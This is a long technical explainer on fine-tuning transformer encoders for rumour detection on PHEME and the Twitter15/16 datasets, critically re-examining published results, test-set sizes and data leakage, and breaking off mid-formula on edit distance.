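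The training program then works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. For each score, this slope is the probability minus the correct answer (1 for the true label, 0 for the other). If the tweet is a rumour, the slopes are −0.17 and +0.17. If it is a non-rumour, they are +0.83 and −0.83, so the correction is about five times as strong. Backpropagation carries the slopes back through the head and all the encoder layers, and each weight w moves a small step against its own slope:

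w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, often 2e-5 (0.00002). The program averages the loss over a batch of posts before each update. Most researchers use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the steps so that a weight typically moves by about η or less per update, however steep the slope. After 90 updates at 2e-5, a typical weight has moved by less than about 0.002, so the encoder stays close to its pre-trained state.

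### How the three encoders differ

BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT use the same kind of layer and differ mainly in size and pre-training. The table also lists two models pre-trained on tweets.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Weights | Pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million | Books and English Wikipedia, 16 GB |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | Same as BERT-base |
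| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 768 | about 125 million | Books, Wikipedia, news and web text, 160 GB |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million | Same as RoBERTa-base |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 66 million | Same as BERT-base |
| BERTweet | 12 | 768 | 135 million | 850 million tweets, 80 GB |
| COVID-Twitter-BERT | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | Same as BERT-large, then COVID-19 tweets |

Papers on rumour detection sometimes get these sizes wrong. Anggrainingsih and colleagues give BERT-large 16 layers, which is its number of attention heads, and describe the vector lengths of 768 and 1,024 as numbers of "hidden layers". They also don't specify which RoBERTa they fine-tuned, which matters because RoBERTa-large has more than three times as many weights as BERT-base. Pelrine and colleagues compare RoBERTa-large with BERT-base, so RoBERTa's advantage in their results may come partly from its size.

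BERT learned from two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, the training program picks 15% of the tokens and the model predicts the originals. The program replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. To fill the gap in "the ___ has cracked, police telling everyone to get out", a model has to use the words on both sides. In the second, the model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text. BERT gets this right 97 to 98% of the time.

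*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but changed its training. BERT was trained for 40 passes over the text using ten copies masked in advance, so each masking pattern appeared four times. RoBERTa's training uses a new pattern on every pass. It also drops next-sentence prediction, raises the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000, uses ten times as much text and runs for longer.

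Some of RoBERTa's changes to BERT's training were measured on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT-large scored 86.6%. RoBERTa-large scored 89.0% when trained on the same books and Wikipedia text, although it processed about three times as many sequences. Adding the other 144 GB of text raised the score by only 0.3 points, and training five times as long added another 0.9. In a separate test on the smaller model, new masks alone made almost no difference. Much of RoBERTa's improvement on this test therefore came from training longer and in larger batches, and relatively little from the extra text.

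### Learning from a larger model

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a "student" model with half of BERT-base's layers so that it would run faster. They copied its starting weights from every second layer of BERT, then trained it to reproduce the predictions of the full model, the "teacher". This method is called knowledge distillation.

A sentence with a gap usually has several plausible answers. Sanh and colleagues give the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", followed by a masked word. BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to words such as "future" and "story". Ordinary training counts only the word that the author actually wrote, while the distillation loss uses the teacher's whole list of probabilities:

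L_distil = −Σᵢ tᵢ ln sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to word i, and sᵢ is the student's. Sanh and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, but the loss needs the sign in order to fall as the student gets closer to the teacher. Both sets of probabilities come from a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so less likely words count for more. At T = 2, for example, the scores of 1.2 and −0.4 from the dam tweet would give 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 0.83 and 0.17. The full training loss is a weighted sum of the distillation loss, the usual masked-word loss and a third term that aligns the directions of the student's and the teacher's internal vectors.

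On GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, DistilBERT scored 77.0 against 79.5 for BERT-base, hence the common claim that it keeps 97% of BERT's performance. DistilBERT depended heavily on BERT, its teacher. Its score fell by 2.96 points without the distillation loss and by 3.69 when training started from random weights instead of weights copied from BERT. Removing the masked-word loss lowered it by only 0.31.

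The 97% is an average, and the losses were uneven. On one GLUE test with about 2,500 training examples, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%. On another with about 3,500, the score fell by about a point, so small training sets do not always hurt DistilBERT. In the tests by Anggrainingsih and colleagues, DistilBERT was usually within a few points of the larger models. In return, it took 410 seconds on a processing task that took BERT-base 668. Anggrainingsih and colleagues describe it as training 60% faster, but Sanh and colleagues measured the speed of the finished model, not training speed.

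### Encoders pre-trained on tweets

BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few hashtags, abbreviations or emoji. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained BERTweet from scratch on 850 million English tweets, using BERT-base's design and RoBERTa's training method. They replaced user names and links with the placeholders @USER and HTTPURL, so posts used to fine-tune BERTweet should have the same replacements. BERTweet has more weights than BERT-base because its vocabulary is larger, at 64,000 tokens. On a test of detecting irony in tweets, BERTweet had an F1 of 74.6%, against 71.0% for RoBERTa-base.

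This advantage does not always carry over to rumours. When Pelrine and colleagues separated rumours from non-rumours in the five large PHEME events, BERTweet and BERT-base scored almost the same. Most of BERTweet's training tweets date from January 2012 to August 2019, a period that includes all of the PHEME events, so its training data may include some of the benchmark tweets. Mu and colleagues raise a similar concern about BERT and BERTweet, since both models came out after the benchmarks.

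Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020), in *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, continued training BERT-large on 22.5 million tweets about the pandemic, which remained after they removed retweets and duplicates from a collection of 160 million. A second version used 97 million tweets. The first version raised the average F1 on five classification tasks from 0.802 to 0.833 and scored no lower than BERT-large on any of them.

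Müller and colleagues describe this as a "marginal improvement" of about 18%, meaning that the new model closed, on average, that share of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On their one COVID-19 task, for instance, F1 rose from 0.931 to 0.949, a gain of less than two points that closed 26% of the gap. None of the five tasks involved judging whether a claim was true, although the model later did well in contests on COVID-19 fake news.

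### Leaving the encoder unchanged

Researchers can also freeze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed and training only a classifier on the vectors it produces. Anggrainingsih, Hassan and Datta did this with the five-event PHEME data in *BERT based classification system for detecting rumours on Twitter* (2021). Their best classifier, a small neural network, had an accuracy of 86.9%. Their later system, which combined a fine-tuned BERT with a similar network, had an accuracy of 87.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have added little, although the two test sets differed in size.

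*BharatGather* (2026) reports a much larger gain on true and false news about public events in India, from 77.3% accuracy with a frozen BERT to 96.1% after partial fine-tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2021 PHEME study took its vectors from the SentenceTransformer library. The encoders in that library have usually had extra training that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so they may need less adjustment than the original BERT.

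Frozen vectors look far worse in *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting disinformation about the life sciences. The researchers averaged each text's token vectors and grouped the texts into four clusters without using the labels. They report 9.4% accuracy for BERT and 1.9% for BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical papers. However, accuracy depends on which cluster is matched to which class, and the best matching of four clusters to four classes always gets at least 25% of the texts right. The published figures probably reflect an arbitrary matching more than the quality of the vectors.

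### Three published recipes

Three much-used studies fine-tune encoders on PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 in quite different ways:

| | Anggrainingsih and colleagues, 2022 | Pelrine and colleagues, 2021 | Mu and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders for tweets | BERT-base, RoBERTa, DistilBERT | Nine, with 4 to 468 million weights | BERT-base, BERTweet |
| Pooling | Mean | CLS vector for most models | CLS vector, as in the original BERT |
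| Head | Separate network with several layers, trained afterwards | One layer, trained with the encoder | One layer, trained with the encoder |
| Learning rate | 5e-5, then 2e-4 for the head | 1e-5 | 2e-5 |
| Batch size | 8, then 512 for the head | 32 | 32 |
| Epochs (passes through the training set) | 10, then up to 1,000 for the head | 50 on most datasets | Up to 10, with early stopping |
| Usual share of posts for training, validation and testing | 67.5%, 22.5%, 10% | 70%, 10%, 20% | 70%, 10%, 20% |

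Devlin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning BERT with a learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5, batches of 16 or 32, and two to four epochs. They found that these settings mattered much less on datasets with more than 100,000 labelled examples. The true-or-false version of Twitter16 has about 410 posts, so the settings could matter a great deal there.

Anggrainingsih and colleagues would have about 277 of those posts for training. In batches of eight, they would give 35 updates per epoch and about 350 in total, at the highest learning rate that Devlin and colleagues recommend. The average slope of the loss over eight posts depends heavily on which eight the program draws, so individual updates can move the weights in unhelpful directions.

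Another risk of training the head separately is that the encoder has already adjusted to the training posts, so the head probably learns from vectors that separate the labels more cleanly than those of new posts would. The 277 posts fit into a single batch of 512, so each epoch is one update, and up to 1,000 updates are plenty for the head to fit these easier examples closely.

The researchers also tried four different heads: a four-layer network, the same network with measures against overfitting, and two convolutional networks with 10 and 18 layers. On the five-event PHEME data, each encoder's accuracy varied by only about one percentage point across the four heads, or about six test posts. There is little reason to expect convolution to help here, because it detects patterns among neighbouring numbers, and neighbouring numbers in a pooled vector have no special relation to each other.

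Pelrine and colleagues train for 50 epochs, far more than Devlin and colleagues recommend. With 288 training posts and batches of 32, there are nine updates per epoch and 450 in total. An encoder with 110 million weights can memorise 288 posts well before training ends. The low learning rate limits overfitting, but a model that has memorised its training posts tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1 even when it is wrong.

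Pelrine and colleagues also used the same settings for every model and did no tuning, which keeps the comparison simple and leaves little room for favouring one model. They blame the untuned settings for the poor results of the encoder DeCLUTR on two large news datasets, where its macro F1 was below 45%, although it did well on the tweets.

Mu and colleagues limit memorisation through early stopping. They measure the loss on the validation set after each epoch and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss. On Twitter16, this means at most 90 updates. The weakness is that the validation set has only 42 posts. One confident mistake with a loss of 4 would raise the average by about 0.1, so a single post could change which version they keep.

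Results also vary between runs with identical settings, because the head starts from random weights and the posts come in random order. Devlin and colleagues found BERT-large sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the validation set. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned models 300 times and found that most of the variation came from a few runs with particularly low scores. Pelrine and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both report averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck. Anggrainingsih and colleagues label their results as the "best" and don't report the spread across runs.

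For a few hundred posts, the training setup of Mu and colleagues seems the safest of the three, since it combines a moderate learning rate with few updates. A larger validation set would make the choice of when to stop training more reliable, but would leave fewer posts for training. Ten epochs of BERT took them less than two minutes on average on one graphics processor, so repeating the training is quick.

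### Encoders in recent use

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 still use encoders released in 2018 and 2019. *BharatGather* (September 2026) fine-tunes BERT. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a BERT-based classifier to estimate the share of fake news on Reddit. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* compares BERT and two encoders for scientific text with Mistral 7B, a model that generates text. It uses mostly encoders because earlier comparisons had favoured them for classifying text.

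*FactGuard* (2025) tests BERT and RoBERTa as encoders in a fake-news detector for English and Chinese. On an English dataset of celebrity news, RoBERTa-base had a macro F1 of 0.805 and BERT 0.784. On Chinese posts from Weibo, BERT had 0.801 and a Chinese version of RoBERTa 0.764. The detector therefore uses RoBERTa for English and BERT for Chinese. RoBERTa does better than BERT on general English tests but may not on a particular dataset, and trying both takes little time.

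ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder released in December 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT. The longer limit makes no difference for a single tweet of about 25 tokens, but would let a detector process a long news article or a whole conversation at once.

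## Scores when posts are split at random

Most published scores on these datasets come from a random split, which assigns posts to the training, validation and test sets by chance. Suppose PHEME had contained eleven tweets about a cracked dam at Eastfield. With 80% of the posts used for training, about nine of those tweets would end up in the training set and two in the test set. A model could then classify those two correctly just because it had been trained on the others with their labels.

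Pelrine and colleagues call this "in-topic" classification. Some real tasks resemble it, such as finding more tweets that push a known conspiracy theory about 5G and COVID-19. In-topic scores are a poor guide to how a detector would handle a new story, and their models all scored below 37% when tested on an event left entirely out of training.

Their study and the 2022 study by Anggrainingsih and colleagues are the two main comparisons of encoders on PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 under random splits. The two studies' results conflict on whether encoder size matters.

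### Nine encoders with the same settings

Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, ran each five times, and reported the mean macro F1 with its standard deviation. The smallest model, BERT-Tiny, has two layers, vectors of 128 numbers and 4 million weights. RoBERTa-large has 355 million weights, about 90 times as many. The table also gives BERT-base and the best earlier result they could find for each task. The numbers of test posts are calculated from the shares they set aside for testing.

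| Data and task | Test posts | Best earlier result | RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, five events, rumour or non-rumour | 1,160 | 87.6 | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 0.4 | 84.7 ± 0.8 |
| PHEME, nine events, true or false | 341 | 82.5 | 93.2 ± 0.9 | 89.9 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PHEME, five events, three-way | 394 | 66.7 | 87.7 ± 1.9 | 81.2 ± 1.4 | 67.3 ± 2.0 |
| PHEME, sample of 2,300, four-way | 230 | 75.3 | 82.5 ± 3.3 | 76.8 ± 2.7 | 61.0 ± 2.5 |
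| Twitter15, four-way | 335 | 91.0 | 81.8 ± 1.5 | 77.5 ± 3.3 | 54.6 ± 3.4 |
| Twitter16, four-way | 184 | 92.4 | 84.8 ± 1.9 | 78.2 ± 4.1 | 48.8 ± 3.9 |
| Twitter15, true or false | 148 | 82.5 | 94.4 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 1.6 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Twitter16, true or false | 82 | 75.9 | 95.7 ± 2.8 | 91.6 ± 4.5 | 77.8 ± 4.9 |

RoBERTa-large beat BERT-Tiny on every task, by between 4.7 and 36 points. The gap was smallest for separating rumours from non-rumours in PHEME. Always answering "non-rumour" gives a macro F1 of 39.8% on that task, and BERT-Tiny's improvement over this baseline is about nine tenths of RoBERTa-large's. A two-layer model can hardly be assessing whether a claim has enough evidence behind it, so under a random split this task probably depends mostly on which words a post contains.

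The gaps are widest on the four-way versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16, but they may exaggerate the effect of model size. All nine models used the same learning rate of 1e-5, which is low for a tiny network. On four-way Twitter16, 50 epochs took about 900 updates, so a typical weight in BERT-Tiny can't have moved by more than about 0.009. BERT-Tiny got about seven times as many updates on the PHEME rumour task, where it scored nearly as well as the larger models. A higher learning rate might have improved its scores on the small datasets.

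Size alone is also a poor predictor of scores among the other models. The largest of the nine, Funnel Transformer, has 468 million weights and scored below BERT-base on seven of the eight tasks. DeCLUTR has 125 million, about as many as BERT-base, and scored 0.3 to 2.9 points higher than it on all eight tasks. Its pre-training included an extra objective designed to give useful vectors for whole sentences, which may have helped when there were only a few hundred labelled posts.

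The researchers focused mainly on the comparison with earlier systems, because many of those also use replies, user profiles or how a post spread. On the true-or-false version of Twitter16, the best earlier system scored 75.9% with a network that combined the tweet's text with how it spread. BERT-Tiny scored 77.8% using only the text of the source post. On three-way PHEME, RoBERTa-large scored 21 points above the previous best.

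But on the four-way versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16, RoBERTa-large scored 9.2 and 7.6 points below a system that links tweets, words and users in one graph. Part of that system's lead may come from the random split, because shared users and words in the graph can connect a test post directly to training posts about the same claim. Pelrine and colleagues also matched only the proportions of the earlier studies' random splits, so their models were not tested on the same set of posts as the earlier systems.

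### Three encoders and four heads

Anggrainingsih and colleagues combined each of three encoders (BERT-base, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) with each of their four heads, which gives twelve systems for every dataset and task. They tested each system on 10% of the posts.

A fine-tuned BERT detected rumours in PHEME with 87.3% accuracy, and one RoBERTa system did so in Twitter16 with 85.3%. Verification scores were higher, and one system classified the true and false tweets of Twitter16 with 97.4% accuracy.

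The researchers concluded that neither a larger encoder nor a more complex head changes the result much. With the four-layer head, average accuracy across the separate datasets, weighted by their size, ranges from 86.7% for DistilBERT to 90.0% for RoBERTa on rumour detection, and from 91.5% to 92.8% on verification.

This doesn't really contradict Pelrine and colleagues. DistilBERT has 66 million weights, 16 times as many as BERT-Tiny, so the 2022 study never tried a very small model. The study's test sets are also too small to show a modest difference. For example, RoBERTa-large led BERT-base by 2.2 points on PHEME in the 2021 comparison, which would be 13 posts in a test set of 579.

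Suppose two models of equal quality are tested on those 579 posts, and exactly one of the two is right on 58 of them. Each model should be right on about 29 of the 58, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √58, or 7.6. A lead of 13 posts is 1.7 standard deviations, and chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in ten. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real advantage of two points, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the encoders are equally good.

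### How many tweets lie behind a percentage

The 97.4% on Twitter16 is 97.436% before rounding, or 38 of 39 tweets classified correctly. One more mistake would have lowered it to 94.9%.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a figure is. For a measured accuracy p on n posts, the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

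For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.974 and n = 39, the centre is 0.932 and the margin 0.064, so the interval runs from about 87% to 99.5%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent draws and tweets about the same claim are not independent.

Here is the same calculation for a measured accuracy of 90% on test sets of different sizes:

| Test posts | Where a test set of this size occurs | 95% interval |
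|---|---|---|
| 39 | Twitter16, true or false, 2022 study | 77 to 96% |
| 82 | Twitter16, true or false, 2021 comparison | 82 to 95% |
| 335 | Twitter15, four-way, 2021 comparison | 86 to 93% |
| 579 | PHEME, five events, 2022 study | 87 to 92% |
| 1,160 | PHEME, five events, 2021 comparison | 88 to 92% |

Another system in the same column of the 2022 results has an accuracy of 88.889%. That cannot come from 39 tweets, since 34 correct would give 87.2% and 35 would give 89.7%. Its accuracy, precision and recall together fit 40 correct out of 45. The true-or-false version of Twitter16 has 412 tweets, so a tenth would be about 41, not 39 or 45. The researchers seem to have drawn a new test set for at least some of the systems, or cleaned the data differently.

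This makes the column hard to interpret, because the scores of systems tested on different tweets differ partly by chance. One system made one mistake on 39 tweets, and the other made five on 45. If both were equally accurate, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test).

Testing twelve systems also makes it more likely that at least one scores well by chance. A system whose true accuracy is 92%, close to what Pelrine and colleagues measured for BERT-base on this task, has a 17% chance of making at most one mistake on 39 tweets. Among twelve independent systems with that accuracy, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. The real chance is lower because the twelve systems share encoders and training data. Even so, the best score in such a table is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on new tweets.

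The Twitter16 rumour task has the same problem, and its classes are also unbalanced. The RoBERTa system's 85.3% accuracy is consistent with 58 correct answers on 68 test tweets, 52 of which were rumours. Answering "rumour" every time would have got 52 right. Compared with that, the system got eight non-rumours right and two rumours wrong. If each of those ten tweets had been a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about 11% of the time. So this test doesn't clearly show that the system learned anything useful about rumours in Twitter16.

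PHEME is larger, but scores on it still vary with the random split. In their 2021 study of frozen BERT vectors, Anggrainingsih and colleagues tested one classifier with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the posts into five random parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Accuracy ranged only from 83.2% to 85.6%, which hid a much wider range in recall for rumours, from 67.9% to 81.5%. The same system missed about a third of the rumours in one test and less than a fifth in another.

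### Merging the datasets

Anggrainingsih and colleagues also merged the datasets for each task, then trained and tested on the mixture. They concluded that more training and testing data improves performance considerably. The journal version, *Evaluating BERT-based language models for detecting misinformation* (2025), also reports "significant performance improvements with larger training and testing data sizes".

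A larger test set narrows the uncertainty of a model's score but doesn't improve the model. A larger training set can improve it, but this is hard to judge from a merged test set, which mixes easy and hard collections. For example, if two separate models scored 87% on 580 posts from one dataset and 95% on 150 posts from another, together they would be right on 88.6% of the 730 posts. A single model trained on both datasets that also scored 88.6% would be no more accurate overall, even though its score is higher than the 87% on the larger dataset.

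The fair baseline is the average of the separate scores, weighted by the size of each dataset. With the four-layer head, the comparison comes out like this:

| Task | Encoder | Separate models, weighted average | Merged data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour or non-rumour | BERT | 89.3% | 88.4% | −0.9 |
| Rumour or non-rumour | RoBERTa | 90.0% | 90.1% | +0.1 |
| Rumour or non-rumour | DistilBERT | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
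| True or false | BERT | 92.4% | 93.6% | +1.2 |
| True or false | RoBERTa | 92.8% | 92.6% | −0.2 |
| True or false | DistilBERT | 91.5% | 92.9% | +1.4 |

The scores don't support the claim that merging considerably improves results. Merging raised scores by about 0.65 points on average and lowered them in two of the six cases. Even DistilBERT's gain of 2.3 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, if the merged rumour data contain all three tweet collections and the test set therefore has about 800 posts. DistilBERT did gain on both tasks, so the smallest encoder may benefit most from extra examples.

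The published figures also contain a mistake. The PHEME scores given for BERT and RoBERTa in the results for separate datasets are swapped in the comparison with the merged data. It isn't clear from the figures alone which version is right, so the first two rows of the table above are uncertain, and so is any claim from this study that one of these encoders beats the other on PHEME.

Averaging the scores of BERT and RoBERTa cancels out the swap. On rumour detection, their separate models average 89.65% and their merged models 89.25%, so merging did not help them, whichever version is correct.

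Merging the datasets may also make the extra examples less useful, because tweets that deny a false rumour have opposite labels in PHEME and in the other two datasets.

### Which differences between models hold up

The advantage of pre-trained vectors over hand-made features is large enough to trust. In the 2021 study, Anggrainingsih and colleagues gave the same four-layer classifier either BERT vectors or 39 features like those Castillo and colleagues had used, such as follower counts and question marks. The classifier correctly labelled 1,468 of 1,737 PHEME test tweets with the vectors (84.5%) and 1,312 with the features (75.5%). Scores were also higher with the vectors for all five other classifiers, by 4.6 to 13 points.

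To reduce overfitting, the researchers added a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random connections during training. Their best reported accuracy with these measures was 86.9%, compared with a cross-validated accuracy of 84.6% without them. This 2.3-point gain is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five test parts, so it is much less certain than the gain over hand-made features.

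The lead of RoBERTa-large over BERT-base also seems real. In the comparison by Pelrine and colleagues, RoBERTa-large was ahead on all eight tasks, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. If the two models were equally good and the tasks independent, it would lead on all eight by chance once in 256 times. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the tasks share many posts. But on most tasks the lead is also several times larger than random variation between runs would explain. The evidence is weakest on the Twitter16 true-or-false task, where the 4.1-point lead amounts to about three tweets.

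RoBERTa-large's advantage in the 2021 comparison probably comes from its extra layers and longer vectors rather than from RoBERTa's training method. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) compares BERT and RoBERTa at nearly equal size, inside three existing detectors that also use the replies. Across Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, BERT was ahead in five of the nine comparisons and RoBERTa in four, and no gap was larger than 0.9 points. However, a detector that also uses replies may depend less on its encoder than one that only has the source post.

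The choice between BERT-base and BERTweet seems to matter just as little. In the 2021 comparison, their scores were within 0.8 points of each other on seven of the eight tasks. BERT-base led by three points on the eighth, the true-or-false version of Twitter15. Pre-training on tweets therefore brought no visible benefit.

DistilBERT scored 2.6 points below BERT on rumour detection with separate datasets and 0.6 points above it with merged data. On verification it scored slightly lower both times. DistilBERT probably loses little or nothing against BERT-base on these tasks, but the test sets are too small to measure the difference precisely.

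These results give no reason to prefer any of the four heads in the 2022 study. On the smaller datasets, a difference of one or two tweets is enough to change their ranking.

### Random splits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish random-split scores on these datasets. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) reports accuracy of 88.31% on Twitter15 and 88.22% on Twitter16, using random five-fold cross-validation on the four-way versions of both. Its system represents each post by weighted counts of 5,000 words, passes information along the reply links, and learns which replies to keep. It doesn't fine-tune an encoder on these data.

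Averaging Xia and Jia's F1 scores for the four classes gives a macro F1 of 88.3% on both datasets, against 81.8% and 84.8% for RoBERTa-large in the 2021 comparison. Replies may therefore help more than a strong encoder on the four-way task, though the two studies used different splits, and Xia and Jia had more posts for training. Their system and its competitors all did relatively poorly when given only the source post.

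The lead over the competitors is much smaller. The runner-up was 0.54 points behind on Twitter15 and 0.86 points behind on Twitter16, or about eight and seven posts. All systems used the same five folds, which makes the comparison fairer than one across different test sets, but Xia and Jia don't report how much the scores varied across the folds.

Several other recent studies keep to similar designs on PHEME:

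- Qazi, Goudar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging BERT, DistilBERT, and TinyBERT for Rumor Detection*, combine three encoders with four classical classifiers and vary the training share between 60%, 70% and 80%. They single out four different pairings as strong, among them BERT with a decision tree and DistilBERT with naive Bayes, so no encoder or classifier stands out. Changing the training share does not by itself keep an event out of the training set.
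- *ISMAF* (2025) uses only the 2,018 PHEME posts that have both text and an image, divided 70-10-20. Always answering "non-rumour" would be right on 70.8% of them, compared with 66.0% for the usual five events, so its accuracies need a higher baseline.
- *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) adds signals from a large language model to a graph network and reports accuracies that often exceed 85% on individual PHEME events. It follows what it calls "the standard benchmark setting" instead of a test ordered strictly by time.

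Small differences in score are even less informative across papers than within one. BiGCN, a graph network that is a common baseline, has an accuracy of 83.2% on Twitter16 in Xia and Jia's tests, but 87.9% in *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model*, where its input is BERT vectors. On Twitter15 the two figures almost agree, at 83.7% and 83.5%. Different inputs and different splits may each explain part of the gap on Twitter16, but at 4.7 points it is more than five times RumorGuard's lead over its closest competitor on that dataset.

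## Checking whether the data give the label away

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no lasting link with truth. Models can benefit from shortcuts under random splits because any regularity the collectors left in the data appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on a feature that should not predict the label, such as the date of a post. If the classifier scores far above chance, a fine-tuned encoder may get part of its score from the same feature. The date is a sensible first check because it requires only the tweet IDs, while checks that involve reading posts or retraining a detector can come later.

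### The date inside a tweet ID

Twitter's servers build each tweet's ID from the clock. Since late 2010, an ID has consisted of a count of milliseconds since 4 November 2010, followed by 22 binary digits that identify the machine and the tweet's place in the queue. Dividing by 2²² and dropping the remainder leaves only the time:

time = ⌊ID / 2²²⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

The result is in milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks.

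Mu and colleagues give 407231 as the first six digits of the ID of a Twitter15 post mourning the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker. An 18-digit ID that begins this way dates from between 19:33 and 19:37 UTC on 1 December 2013, the day after the crash. One that begins with 407 dates from between early on 1 December and late on 3 December. In general, the first three digits of an 18-digit ID fix the date to within 2.8 days, and the first two to within 28 days.

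Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on only these two or three digits. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the label, each trained on a different random sample of the posts. With a single number as input, a tree can only divide the timeline into periods and give each period the most common label among its training posts. If most training posts from the first days of December 2013 are true, the tree labels a test post from those days "true".

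These are the F1 scores on the four-way version of Twitter15, where chance is about 25%:

| Input | False | True | Unverified | Non-rumour | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two digits of the ID | 62.4 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 72.1 |
| First three digits of the ID | 73.0 | 69.5 | 79.7 | 98.2 | 80.1 |
| Best published system | 92.9 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 91.0 |

BERT-base, which used the text of the tweets, had a macro F1 of 77.5%. The classifier that used the three digits scored higher than BERT-base and five of the other eight language models in the comparison. On Twitter16, it came close to the best published result, a macro F1 of 92.4%.

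In Twitter15, the date identifies non-rumours almost perfectly, which suggests that they come from different periods than the rumours. Mu and colleagues found that the true and false posts in their two-way version of Twitter16 do not overlap in time, so a single cut-off date could separate them. RoBERTa-large's score of 95.7% on that version is therefore weak evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

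Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, repeated the test with two labels, true and false, and got an F1 of over 80% from the date alone on both datasets. Their class sizes show that they counted non-rumours as true, which probably made the task easier.

PHEME does much better on this check. With four labels and all nine events, random guessing scored 26.8%, two digits 25.6% and three digits 43.5%. Three digits probably help because they reveal the event. Most PHEME events mix rumours and non-rumours, so the event alone doesn't determine the four-way label. Knowing the event helps more with verification, where an event's most common verdict is usually right.

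The test should use more digits on newer tweets. Tweets since late May 2018 have 19-digit IDs, so the first three digits cover 28 days instead of 2.8. Pelrine and colleagues also used three digits on two collections of COVID-19 tweets and found little or no leakage, but each window was about a month long. A fourth digit would have made the test as strict as it was on Twitter15.

### Words that come with one label

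BERT does not see tweet IDs, so the date can help it only through the wording of the posts. Names in the news are an obvious route. Pelrine and colleagues counted the tweets that mention the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election:

| Word | Dataset | True | False | Unverified | Non-rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Twitter15 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Trump | Twitter15 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
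| Clinton | Twitter16 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Trump | Twitter16 | 0 | 18 | 39 | 6 |

A model trained on either dataset can learn that tweets mentioning Trump are never labelled true. In Twitter15, they are never labelled false either, and 68% are labelled unverified, compared with 25% of all tweets. These patterns reflect when and from where the collectors took the tweets in each class, not how reliable claims about Trump are.

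Other words identify a single story. In Twitter16, "Steve" strongly predicts the label "false" because the dataset contains 12 identical tweets about the adoption of Steve Jobs and five that are nearly identical. In Twitter15, Wu and Hooi found "paul walker" in 78 of the 80 posts about the actor's death, all labelled "true". Those 78 posts make up 21% of the true class. A random split that holds out a fifth of the dataset would put about 16 of them in the test set.

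Large events like this one are common. Wu and Hooi found that events with more than five posts make up over 70% of both Twitter15 and Twitter16.

Thibault and colleagues searched for such words without choosing names in advance. They trained a random forest on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out words such as "the", and flagged Twitter15, Twitter16 and four other collections of short claims. One of the four is TruthSeeker2023, a set of political tweets in which nearly every one that mentions a politician other than Trump is labelled "false".

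PHEME passed the check, but Thibault and colleagues describe its labels as rumour and non-rumour, so the result seems to apply only to detection. In verification, words like "ottawa" or "prince" could reveal a lot about the label, since nearly all the rumours about the Prince concert are false.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

A dataset can also contain the same text several times. Identical posts are easy to find, but many copies differ by a word or a punctuation mark. Mu and colleagues looked for these using the Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program computes it by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two texts, a and b:

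d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j

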